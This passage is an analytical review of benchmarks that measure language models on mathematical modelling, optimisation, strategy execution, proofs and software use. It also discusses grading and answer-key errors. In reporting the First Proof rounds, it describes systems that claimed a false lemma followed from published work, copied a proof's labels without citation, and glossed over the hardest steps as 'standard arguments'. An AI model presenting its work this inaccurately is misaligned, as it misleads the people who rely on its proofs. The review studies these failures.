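| Problem formulation | Define the inputs, outputs, target quantities and limits |
| Assumption development | State and justify simplifications |
| Model construction | Write down the equations or algorithm |
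| Model solving | Derive or compute a solution |
| Code implementation | Turn the method into a working program |
| Result analysis | Interpret the results and test whether they hold up |

The main comparison covered o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of them a reasoning model. None was among the strongest models available by April 2026. All four followed the same fixed procedure, writing up one subtask after another and then combining the results. Liu and colleagues describe no step in which a model could run its code.

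The models did best at identifying and formulating the problem, which Liu and colleagues describe as close to expert level. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for assumptions, model construction and model solving, and typically 2 or 3 for code and result analysis. Elsewhere, the study groups model solving with code and result analysis and reports scores of about 5 or below for all three. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones at the early stages, but going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters hardly improved performance at the late stages.

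This contradicts the idea that models fail mainly because they can't put a situation into mathematical form. But the study defines "formulation" narrowly and counts writing down the equations as model construction. The language models were good at working out what the problem required, mediocre at building a mathematical model of it, and poor at showing that the model worked.

The study examines three reports in detail, and their scores show how uneven a single report can be. The table gives the average over each report's four subtasks, out of 10:

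| Stage | Radar tracking | Properties of molecules | Swelling in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Problem formulation | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Assumption development | 7.9 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Model construction | 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Model solving | 5.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Code implementation | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Result analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

The radar report described a sophisticated method and included a program that could not run and produced no results. The report on molecules failed earlier in the cycle, because the model solved a different problem from the one it was given. The contest had prescribed steps for filtering the data, and the model replaced them with more elaborate ones without showing that they were equivalent.

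Most other failures were less dramatic. Models often stated reasonable assumptions but didn't test them, and they rarely made unrealistic ones. In roughly three-quarters of the subtasks with low code scores, nobody could have reproduced the results from what the report contained. (The study's text and tables give somewhat different percentages for these causes, though they agree on these points.)

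The reliability of the scores depends on the grading. A language model drafted specific criteria for each subtask and stage, experts checked them, and a language model then graded the reports. Three students who had won medals in modelling contests also graded reports using the same criteria. Agreement between their scores and the automatic ones was 0.673, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a generic rubric, which used broad headings such as "modelling rigour", agreement was only 0.012.

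That contrast exaggerates the difference. The experts used the new criteria themselves, which favours those criteria. The measure also compares actual scores, not just rankings. If the experts gave three reports 3, 5 and 7, rubric scores of 7, 8 and 9 would agree poorly with theirs despite putting the reports in the same order. Scores from the generic rubric did cluster between about 6.5 and 8.5. Still, the radar report scored at least 8.5 under every heading of that rubric, which is hard to defend for a report whose program couldn't run.

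The generic rubric came from *MM-Agent*, a 2025 system for writing such reports that reportedly outperformed human expert solutions by 11.88% on problems from another contest. If that comparison relied on the rubric, it is weak evidence that the system is better than people at mathematical modelling. Liu and colleagues give stage scores only for reports by models, so their study doesn't show how well a human team would have done on the same criteria.

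The low scores for code need a similar caution. The judge had instructions to rely only on the text of the report, so a model that left out its program lost marks even if it could have written one. Human contestants can also run a program, read the error message and try again. The models could not, and they might do much better at the late stages if they could.

### Competition problems retold as stories

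There is also evidence that formulation is the main difficulty. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retold mathematics competition problems as realistic stories with the same underlying mathematics. In a further version, they replaced some of the given facts with small puzzles. For example, instead of specifying 25 indicator lights, a problem might give the number of different pairs of lights as 300. The reader can then recover the number of lights, since 25 × 24 / 2 = 300.

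The next table shows how many problems four of the models solved out of the 60 in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition. Each model had one attempt at each version.

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 49 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 39 | 38 |
| o3 | 48 | 42 | 38 |

Every model did worse on the stories than on the original competition problems. Those problems were public, so part of the drop could be due to some models having seen them in training.

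Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the failures of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. About 80% involved a wrong formulation. In one case, a gear could make at most six rotations per minute, and DeepSeek-R1 failed to conclude that each rotation must take at least 10 seconds.

However, Cao and colleagues based the 80% figure only on failures where the same model had solved the problem in its original form. This excludes most of the problems where the mathematics itself was too hard, so one would expect most of the remaining failures to be misreadings of the story.

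In one test, GPT-5 had about as much difficulty formulating problems as solving them. When asked to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story, it was right 81.4% of the time. When its formulation was right, it also answered the full problem correctly 82.7% of the time. Smaller models were much worse at solving. Qwen3-8B formulated 73.8% of the problems correctly but solved only 60.7% of those.

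These figures are approximate because the models gave the formulation and the solution in separate answers. About 14% of GPT-5's correct solutions were paired with a formulation that the automatic judge had marked wrong. Either the judge was mistaken or the model interpreted the problem differently the second time.

Splitting the work into two stages did not help. Qwen3-14B averaged 57.7% when it solved the stories directly and 56.2% when it first wrote a formulation and then worked from that alone. After training in writing formulations, the average fell to 24.6%. Training on complete solutions worked much better. The base version of the same model solved 11.0% of the 2024 AIME stories before training, 39.0% after training on ordinary problems, and 52.5% after training on a mixture of both.

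Retelling a problem can also change it by accident. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, each at most 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In the published version with hidden facts, three drones take whole steps, and each number of steps "must remain below" a certain power of 3. The story allows 250 steps but not 2,000, so the power must be 729. But "below 729" excludes 729 itself, which the original allowed. Taken literally, the new wording removes 12,313 triples and changes the remainder, so a model that read the story carefully could get a different answer from the original one.

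Even a perfect retelling tests only part of modelling, because the story has one right formulation and one right answer. The model never has to choose its assumptions or decide whether a result is good enough. The contest requires both, which helps explain why the two studies find different weaknesses.

### Optimisation problems

Optimisation problems can separate formulating from calculating. The task is to find the best choice under certain limits, and the formulation has three parts: the variables (the quantities to choose), the objective (the quantity to make as large or small as possible) and the constraints (the conditions any solution must meet).

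In the bus example, the variable is the number of buses, *x*, and the objective is to make *x* as small as possible. The constraints are that 36*x* must be at least 1,128 and that *x* must be a whole number. A program called a solver can then find the best value. If the modeller forgets the whole-number constraint, the solver will return 31.33 without an error message.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten standard types of optimisation problem at increasing sizes. The models worked in one of three ways: in text alone, with ordinary Python calculations but no solver, or by writing a formulation for a solver to complete. The table shows the percentage of the hardest problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly:

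| Problem | Text alone | Python, no solver | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip through a set of cities | 2.0 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Most valuable load within a weight limit | 45.6 | 78.6 | 95.7 |
| Cheapest flow of goods through a network | 0.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

With a solver, the model only has to formulate the problem and write it as code. It did this correctly for all of the hardest network problems, none of which it could solve in text alone. On textbook problems like these, calculation was a larger obstacle than formulation, which fits the contest results.

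Chen and colleagues then looked for changes that would make the models fail even with a solver. Using more complicated language or adding a constant to the objective made little difference, but adding a few simple constraints reduced accuracy on every type of problem they tried. For the round trip, they ruled out the road between two of the cities and required the route to use exactly one of two other roads. These constraints hardly make the mathematics harder, but the models sometimes left out a condition or wrote it down wrongly.

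Chen and colleagues conclude that constraints are the main weakness once a solver does the calculating. They suspect that models rely on formulations common in their training data, which rarely include such extra constraints. The evidence about constraints is good, but the experiment hardly tests whether models can write objectives. Adding a constant to the objective doesn't change which solution is best, so a model could ignore it and still choose the right route. A real objective might have to balance cost, delay and fairness, which could be much harder to write.

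The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) also points to constraints. It ranks missing or incorrect ones as the most common error in formulations, ahead of wrong variable types, misread numbers and wrong objectives. The missing whole-number condition in the bus example would count as a wrong variable type.

The survey also quotes results from ReLoop, a much harder test. A solver could complete 91.1% of the programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for it, but only 0.5% of the model's formulations were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Yet the same DeepSeek model formulated all of the hardest network problems correctly for Chen and colleagues. A model's ability to formulate a problem therefore depends heavily on how closely the problem resembles a textbook one, and a program that runs is poor evidence that the formulation is right.

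*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such mistakes semantic errors. Syntactic errors, by contrast, stop the program from running or leave the solver with no possible solution. Semantic errors are harder to fix because they cause no visible failure. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model to tell faithful formulations from plausible but wrong ones, and used it to guide a search for corrections. On complex problems, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.6% over the best competing method. In *NLData2Opt* (October 2026), models also had to derive some of the numbers from data, and their programs likewise ran more often than they gave the right result.

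### What a benchmark counts as correct

Most of these tests compare only the final value of the objective with a reference answer, so a wrong formulation can pass. Suppose the bus company owns 40 buses. A formulation that leaves out this limit still gives 32 for 1,128 people, so it passes. For 1,500 people it gives 42, more than the company owns. Checking a formulation with several sets of numbers would catch some of these mistakes.

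The marking rule can also hide the kind of error in the bus example. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) accepts a formulation if its best value matches the reference with either whole-number or fractional variables. A formulation that omits the requirement for whole buses could still pass under this rule, because solving it with whole numbers gives 32. The rule is reasonable when a problem doesn't make clear whether fractions are allowed, but it makes models look better at a step where they are known to make mistakes.

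Wrong reference answers usually have the opposite effect. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 reference answers are wrong. A perfect model would score 90. A model that solves 80% of the problems would score about 72, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly and never match the wrong references. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18. A model would also gain points for making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. On a small benchmark such as IndustryOR, which has 100 questions from industry, a few wrong reference answers could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

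Chen and colleagues generate the numbers for each problem and have a solver compute the best value, so the answers don't have to be written by hand. A language model then rewrites the problem as a realistic story, and an automatic check compares the story with the original. Using a solver makes calculation errors unlikely, but the reference answer is right only if the story keeps every condition of the original problem.

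## Carrying out a known solution strategy

A correctly formulated problem still needs a method for solving it. Three abilities are easy to confuse: naming a suitable method when asked, choosing it unprompted, and carrying it out to the end.

For example, any *n* + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* include two where one divides the other. Someone who has seen similar problems may suggest proving this with the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than groups, two objects must share a group. That is the right method, but the proof still needs a choice of groups. Grouping numbers by their largest odd divisor works, which puts 3, 6 and 12 together. There are only *n* odd numbers up to 2*n*, so two of the chosen numbers share a group, and the smaller divides the larger.

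A model could fail here by not identifying the principle, not finding the groups, or miscounting the odd numbers. Researchers can isolate execution errors by putting the whole method in the prompt.

### Following a strategy given in the prompt

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule gives the shortest solution, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

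In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of this kind at increasing sizes. Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew, and stating the solution strategy in the prompt hardly helped, as Pushkin and Abbé recount in *LEAD* (2026).

Two features of the test weaken its apparent evidence that models can't follow a method they have in front of them. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the list would fill more than 160,000 tokens, and a model that reaches its token limit fails without having made a mistake. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study were also unsolvable, because no sequence of crossings obeys the rules with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three.

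In a reply that lists the model Claude Opus as an author, Lawsen reported that the same models could write a Python function that produced the complete solution to the puzzle. So they could express the method correctly as a program, but that doesn't show that they could apply it thousands of times without running code.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge it required, then measured how many steps the models could execute. The researchers attribute much of the decline on long tasks to the models' own earlier mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely. If so, the error rate rises during a task, and the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which assumes a constant rate, is too optimistic.

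### Giving the model one step at a time

If a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones, hiding its earlier work from it should help. Pushkin and Abbé tested this in March 2026 on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, giving models the best strategy in the prompt but no tools.

In Checkers Jumping, *n* red pieces and *n* blue pieces stand in a row with an empty square between them, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. With one piece of each colour, red slides into the gap, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. In general the puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With 12 pieces of each colour, that is only 168 moves, so the length of the answer would not explain a model's failure.

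Pushkin and Abbé made a new call to the model for every move, giving it the rules, the strategy and the current position, but none of the earlier moves. This usually worked better than having the model write out the whole solution. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger puzzles when it could make any number of moves in each call.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the small reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can correct errors at that rate. If nine attempts at a step were independent and each had an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,000 times.

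In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. If a model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine attempts is wrong about 73% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time. Checking a proof repeatedly also doesn't help when every check misses the same flaw.

With 12 pieces a side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle by taking isolated steps, and it succeeded in only 16% of runs with voting. Pushkin and Abbé had it look ahead whenever its attempts at a step disagreed. It predicted the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the final choice depended on all these predictions. Looking ahead can help the model notice a bad move, which often leads to trouble a few moves later. Success rose to 56%. With the same method, GPT-5.2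 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces a side, which take 323 moves.

Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty doesn't lie in the puzzle alone. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have since replaced them, so these sizes don't show the limits of current models. The more lasting finding is that a model can follow a strategy almost perfectly and still fail at the same step every time.

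### University proofs with and without a recipe

A proof strategy usually leaves some of the work for the solver to figure out, whereas a puzzle strategy specifies every move. How much is left varies by subject. A student can solve the differential equation d*y*/d*x* = *xy* by moving everything involving *y* to one side and everything involving *x* to the other, then integrating both sides. Combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, has fewer such standard methods, and a proof may depend on inventing an object with the right properties.

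*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared ten mathematical subjects using 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed only minor gaps in the explanation.

Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4% of all problems and GPT-5 Pro passed 76.8%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed every differential equations problem, but in combinatorics Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only 9.1%. GPT-5 Pro's average mark was 0.84 overall and 0.72 in discrete mathematics.

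Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving a template for a proof but have trouble searching a finite set of possibilities for an object that works. The perfect scores in differential equations show that some models can carry out a standard method reliably. The explanation for the low scores is less certain, because the study compares subjects rather than problems with and without a standard method. The combinatorics set may also be small, since 3 and 1 correct answers out of 11 would give the scores of 27.3% and 9.1%.

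Most of the automatic graders they describe were too generous, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs when human experts passed 67.7%.

### What failed olympiad proofs lack

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, looked more closely at failures in combinatorics. Ten models each made four attempts at 100 olympiad problems, and an automatic judge marked the proofs out of 7. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 65.4% of the available marks. The table gives the main fault in proofs that fell short of full marks:

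| Main fault | Share |
|---|---|
| The central idea of the argument is missing | 41.2% |
| A false lemma, faulty induction, unjustified leap or missing case | 25.5% |
| The proof aims at the wrong statement | 20.0% |
| Unusable format, or no mark given | 11.0% |
| Other mathematical errors | 2.3% |

In the divisibility example, a proof that cites the pigeonhole principle but never finds the groups would be missing its central idea. Such faults were more common than false lemmas, bad inductions, leaps in reasoning and missing cases combined. So on these problems, models lacked a workable strategy more often than they made mistakes carrying one out.

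That conclusion may not hold for the strongest models. The table pools all ten models, six of which averaged less than 25% and so produced most of the failed proofs. A better model might find the central idea more often and fail later in the argument.

Half of the problems also required an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program then checked. One famous example, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. A full solution has to prove that fewer tiles can't work and show an arrangement of 2,112 that does. None of the models solved this problem.

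A model can match a stronger prover at finding objects. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6 each produced a valid object in 75% of their attempts, but on the other half of the problems, which required only a proof, Kimi-K2.6 scored 43.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4%.

The four best models also scored higher on the half of the problems that required an object than on the half that didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that construction is what makes combinatorics hard for models. However, the two halves contain different problems, and the category that Zhang and colleagues label "existence and construction" was the hardest for all four.

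### Research problems with unpublished solutions

When the solution to a problem is public, a model may have seen it in training. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this by using questions from current research whose proofs nobody has published. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project in February, describes it as a test of the last and best-defined stage of research, when mathematicians already have a question and a framework. The model still has to find a strategy and carry it out.

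Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think failed on nearly all of the ten questions in the first round, which had no formal marking. They classified the failures using comments by the mathematicians who had set the questions.

Much of the execution in the following three examples was sound, but each answer was flawed. In the first, a model was asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution, but not one that uses this distribution in its own definition. It answered with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that uses the distribution in its definition. In the second, a model correctly smoothed a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the smoothed pieces fitted together. In the third, a model introduced a false claim as "a fundamental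 result" and then reasoned correctly from it.

*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI companies also tried the questions with internal models, which did far better than the public ones. But these attempts don't give a clean success rate. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts.

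For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had up to 24 hours in late May and early June and received no human help. At least two expert referees read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

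For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls one or more models many times and has them check the work). Howlett puts its score at six or seven, because some solutions were borderline. ProofCouncil's main model, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, scored four or five by Howlett's count when it worked alone. The ProofCouncil run cost $3,186, and the ChatGPT-5.5 Pro run cost $117.

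Problem 2 was a particularly direct test of using a known strategy. The mathematician Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Problem 2 was a variant that required a different kind of map, so the published theorem didn't apply directly. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the systems made the connection unprompted and adapted the old proof correctly. Two of the three copied its labels without citing it.

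Problem 3 shows the opposite pattern. Some people hold shares that add up to 1, and each person independently attends a meeting with probability *p*. For which *p* do those present hold at least a fraction *p* of the shares with probability at least *p*, however the shares are divided? The people who posed the problem had linked it to an old conjecture about sums of numbers, and a partial result on that conjecture showed that this holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

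ProofCouncil derived a condition but didn't recognise it as a case of the same conjecture, so it missed the paper's result. It did prove the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* for every positive integer *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. The referees judged the mathematics correct and passed it.

Another system based its answer to Problem 3 on a false lemma, to which the referees found a counterexample. The system said the lemma followed from published work, but the result doesn't seem to appear there. The referees often saw a similar problem in other solutions, which treated routine steps in minute detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A long proof that looks careful is therefore less reassuring from a system than from a person.

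Persistence was an advantage, however. Abouzaid told Howlett of a case where an AI carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models can't carry out a strategy.

By October 2026 the best system had solved nine problems out of ten in a third round. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem had a correct solution from at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models:

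| System | Models used | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The top three systems could search the web. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than that model did alone, so a harness doesn't always help. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, which was reasonable because a wrong solution could now score below zero, while a blank one scored zero.

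ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second round. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the marking rules changed. For the same reason, the rise from seven to nine is only a rough measure of progress.

### Whether models favour counterexamples

If models are better at some strategies than others, their best-known results may suggest which. In August 2026 Gowers observed that almost all of these results were counterexamples or examples, not proofs of general theorems. They included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, and the first "non-sofic" group, something group theorists had long sought.

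Gowers doubts that this reflects a special talent for counterexamples, partly because the category is hard to define. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this means that some number *N* exists beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody would describe *N* as an example that Vinogradov found. Whether an example is a *counter*example also depends on what people expected, and few experts strongly believed that non-sofic groups didn't exist.

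Proving theorems also involves searching for objects. Someone attempting a proof by induction may need to find a stronger statement that makes the induction work. A special ability to find things that exist should therefore help with proofs.

Gowers suggests instead that models benefit from knowing a great deal of mathematics and making many attempts quickly. Some ways of finding an example suit these strengths, such as trying standard objects or choosing one at random. Others depend more on judgement, as when a mathematician starts with an object that doesn't work, diagnoses what is wrong with it, and uses that to choose a better one. Because many changes are possible at every stage, it matters a lot to sense early which direction is worth pursuing.

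In his conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, Gowers found this sense less developed than in people. The model would often fail to answer a question but report reducing it to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He presents this as an impression rather than a measurement, and thinks models may well acquire this sense soon.

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* notes that another outlet reduced the argument to a claim that models are strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. On calculation, this is nearly the opposite of the common summary, and Gowers had made neither claim.

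Later results support his doubts that models have a special talent for counterexamples. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes only 78 of them (21%) as counterexamples and most as general proofs. But the count covers all 372, so it doesn't show whether counterexamples still dominate among the most famous results.

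A list of successes can't show how often a model finds a strategy that works. OpenAI's 372 results, some of them partial, came from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its set of problems in advance, choosing 68 open questions for their interest and difficulty and setting a budget of $300 for each. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

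## What software tools and corrected benchmarks change

Many of the low scores in earlier studies came from models working in text alone, and some came from tests that contained mistakes. In newer studies, models can run software, or experts correct the test before the models are scored. Both changes raise scores, sometimes by a lot, but models still make certain errors.

### How a model uses software

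Suppose a model has to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. With a code tool, it works in a loop:

- It decides what to compute. The squared distance to a point on the curve is *x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)², and the task is to find the smallest value of this.
- It writes a short program that does so.
- Ordinary software runs the program and returns the result, 17, as text.
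- The model reads the result and either writes more code or gives its answer.

Only the third step, running the program, is exact. In the others the model is still predicting tokens, so it may never call the tool, may write a program that correctly computes the wrong formula, or may miscopy the output. *AI-rithmetic* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers accurately when it could run code, and that its remaining errors came from not calling the tool or miscopying the total. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, also lists errors such as choosing a tool that can't do the job and submitting an answer without checking it.

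A model can receive the right result and disregard it. In the curve problem, from *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model had already reasoned its way to 18. The program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still answered 18. Xu and colleagues looked for this behaviour in four open models on four sets of difficult problems. It accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers for every model on every set.

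Always trusting the program would also be unsafe, because its code may be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore used the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its own code. If it was high, they inserted an instruction to accept the result, and otherwise one to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the 15% figure may not apply to frontier models.

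A model can still reach a wrong answer after being given a correct intermediate result. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) had models predict the output of programs. When a model made a computation error, the researchers returned the correct part of its reasoning, added a verified result, and asked it to finish. About 40% of the errors remained.

Software can also change how a model argues. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 competition problems where code helps but can't supply the whole solution. With code, the average share of correct final answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini's rose from 45.1% to 64.4%. Among solutions with correct answers, arithmetic errors became rarer, but unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions became more common. For example, a model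 might check many cases by computer and then state the general result as if proved.

The effect was modest. GPT-5, which judged the solutions, preferred the working done without code in 52.4% of comparisons on average, but it preferred the working done with code for Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat results only as hints improved its working but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%.

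### Research problems with SageMath

SageMath is a free computer algebra system that mathematicians use for tasks such as factoring polynomials, counting arrangements and testing conjectures on small cases. In July 2026, Snopov and Magai measured how much it helps LLM agents on 133 problems from research papers (*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*). The answer to each problem is a number or a formula.

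Fifteen systems attempted every problem once without software and once with it. In the second case, a system could make up to 15 calls, and each program could run for 45 seconds. The table gives the percentage of problems that ten of the systems solved:

| Model | Without software | With SageMath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
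| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1 | 48.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1 | 42.9 |

All fifteen models did better with SageMath, by 9.7 points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, largely because it solved 63% of the problems whose answer is a formula, up from 27% without the software. GPT-5.5 gained 7.5 points, or ten problems.

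One problem was to find a formula for a property of a family of knots, with one knot for each whole number *p* from 2 upwards. SageMath has no command to compute this property, so GPT-5.5 computed a related polynomial for small values of *p* and extracted a number from each. For *p* = 2 to 6 these numbers were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the model proposed the formula *p* − 1, then varied another parameter to see whether the pattern held. The formula is correct, though the calculations support it without proving it. The model also relied on known theory about such knots.

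Other runs went badly because the model couldn't operate the software. Programs stopped with an error 2,547 times. The most common fault was giving a function the wrong type of object. The second most common was referring to variables from an earlier program, which no longer existed because every call started afresh. Grok 4.3 kept writing code with syntax errors.

The models differed most in how they responded to a failed software call. GPT-5.5's next call worked 77% of the time, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model using software still has to choose calculations that can finish. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to start searches that were far too large and then try slight variations of them, and 41% of its calls ran out of time.

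Heavy use of the software did not indicate success. The best models usually needed only three or four rounds, apparently to check an answer they had already reached. DeepSeek-V3.2 used its full allowance on 90 of the 133 problems. Long runs don't necessarily cause failure, since a model that hasn't solved a problem will keep using the software.

Eleven problems remained unsolved by any system, with or without SageMath, and four were solved only without it. In combinatorics, where trying small cases often reveals a pattern, the average score rose from 41% to 60% with SageMath. In group theory, no model exceeded 44%, although SageMath has extensive functions for the subject. Snopov and Magai think that the unsolved problems require theoretical insight that computation can't provide.

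The average gain of 9.7 points reflects more than access to SageMath. The models that had it could also look up its documentation, received different instructions and worked in repeated rounds, using between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens. Snopov and Magai also chose problems that suited computation, so the gain would probably be smaller on research mathematics in general. An automatic comparison had rejected about a third of the accepted answers before a panel of three models, all of which were also being tested, approved them, so small differences between models mean little.

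### The Leipzig questions

One might expect software to matter less when a question isn't mainly about calculation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians, most written at or around a workshop in May 2026. Every question has a definite answer, and the guidelines ruled out questions that were hard only because of a computation.

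In the spring, models generally did worse with code execution because they resorted to brute-force searches and ran out of time. The organisers therefore switched code execution off for the first round, in which GPT-5.5 did best with 44 correct answers.

By September the effect had reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code. Without code, it often used up its tokens on repeated web searches, and it left 16 questions unanswered, half of its 32 failures. The run with code also used a higher effort setting, which may account for some of the improvement.

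GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions in September with web search and code execution. This is more than twice GPT-5.5's score in the spring, but the increase reflects better models as well as the tools. The questions, though not the answers, had also been public since June, before any of the September models came out. Only one question remains unsolved across all rounds.

Some apparent failures turned out to be mistakes in the answer key. An AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible problems. Contributors then revised 12 questions, and the organisers removed three. In later rounds, contributors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

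Such mistakes also occur outside Leipzig. Stump and colleagues point to FrontierMath, a widely used collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. After a similar review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had errors. When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, the key may well be wrong.

### Physics benchmarks re-marked by experts

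Physics problems combine several of the skills at issue, because the solver has to choose the right equations as well as solve them. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six benchmarks on which frontier models had mostly scored poorly. They assigned each apparent error to one of three causes:

- Model error: the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
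- Grader error: the model's answer is right, but the marking system rejected it.
- Benchmark error: the question or the reference answer is faulty.

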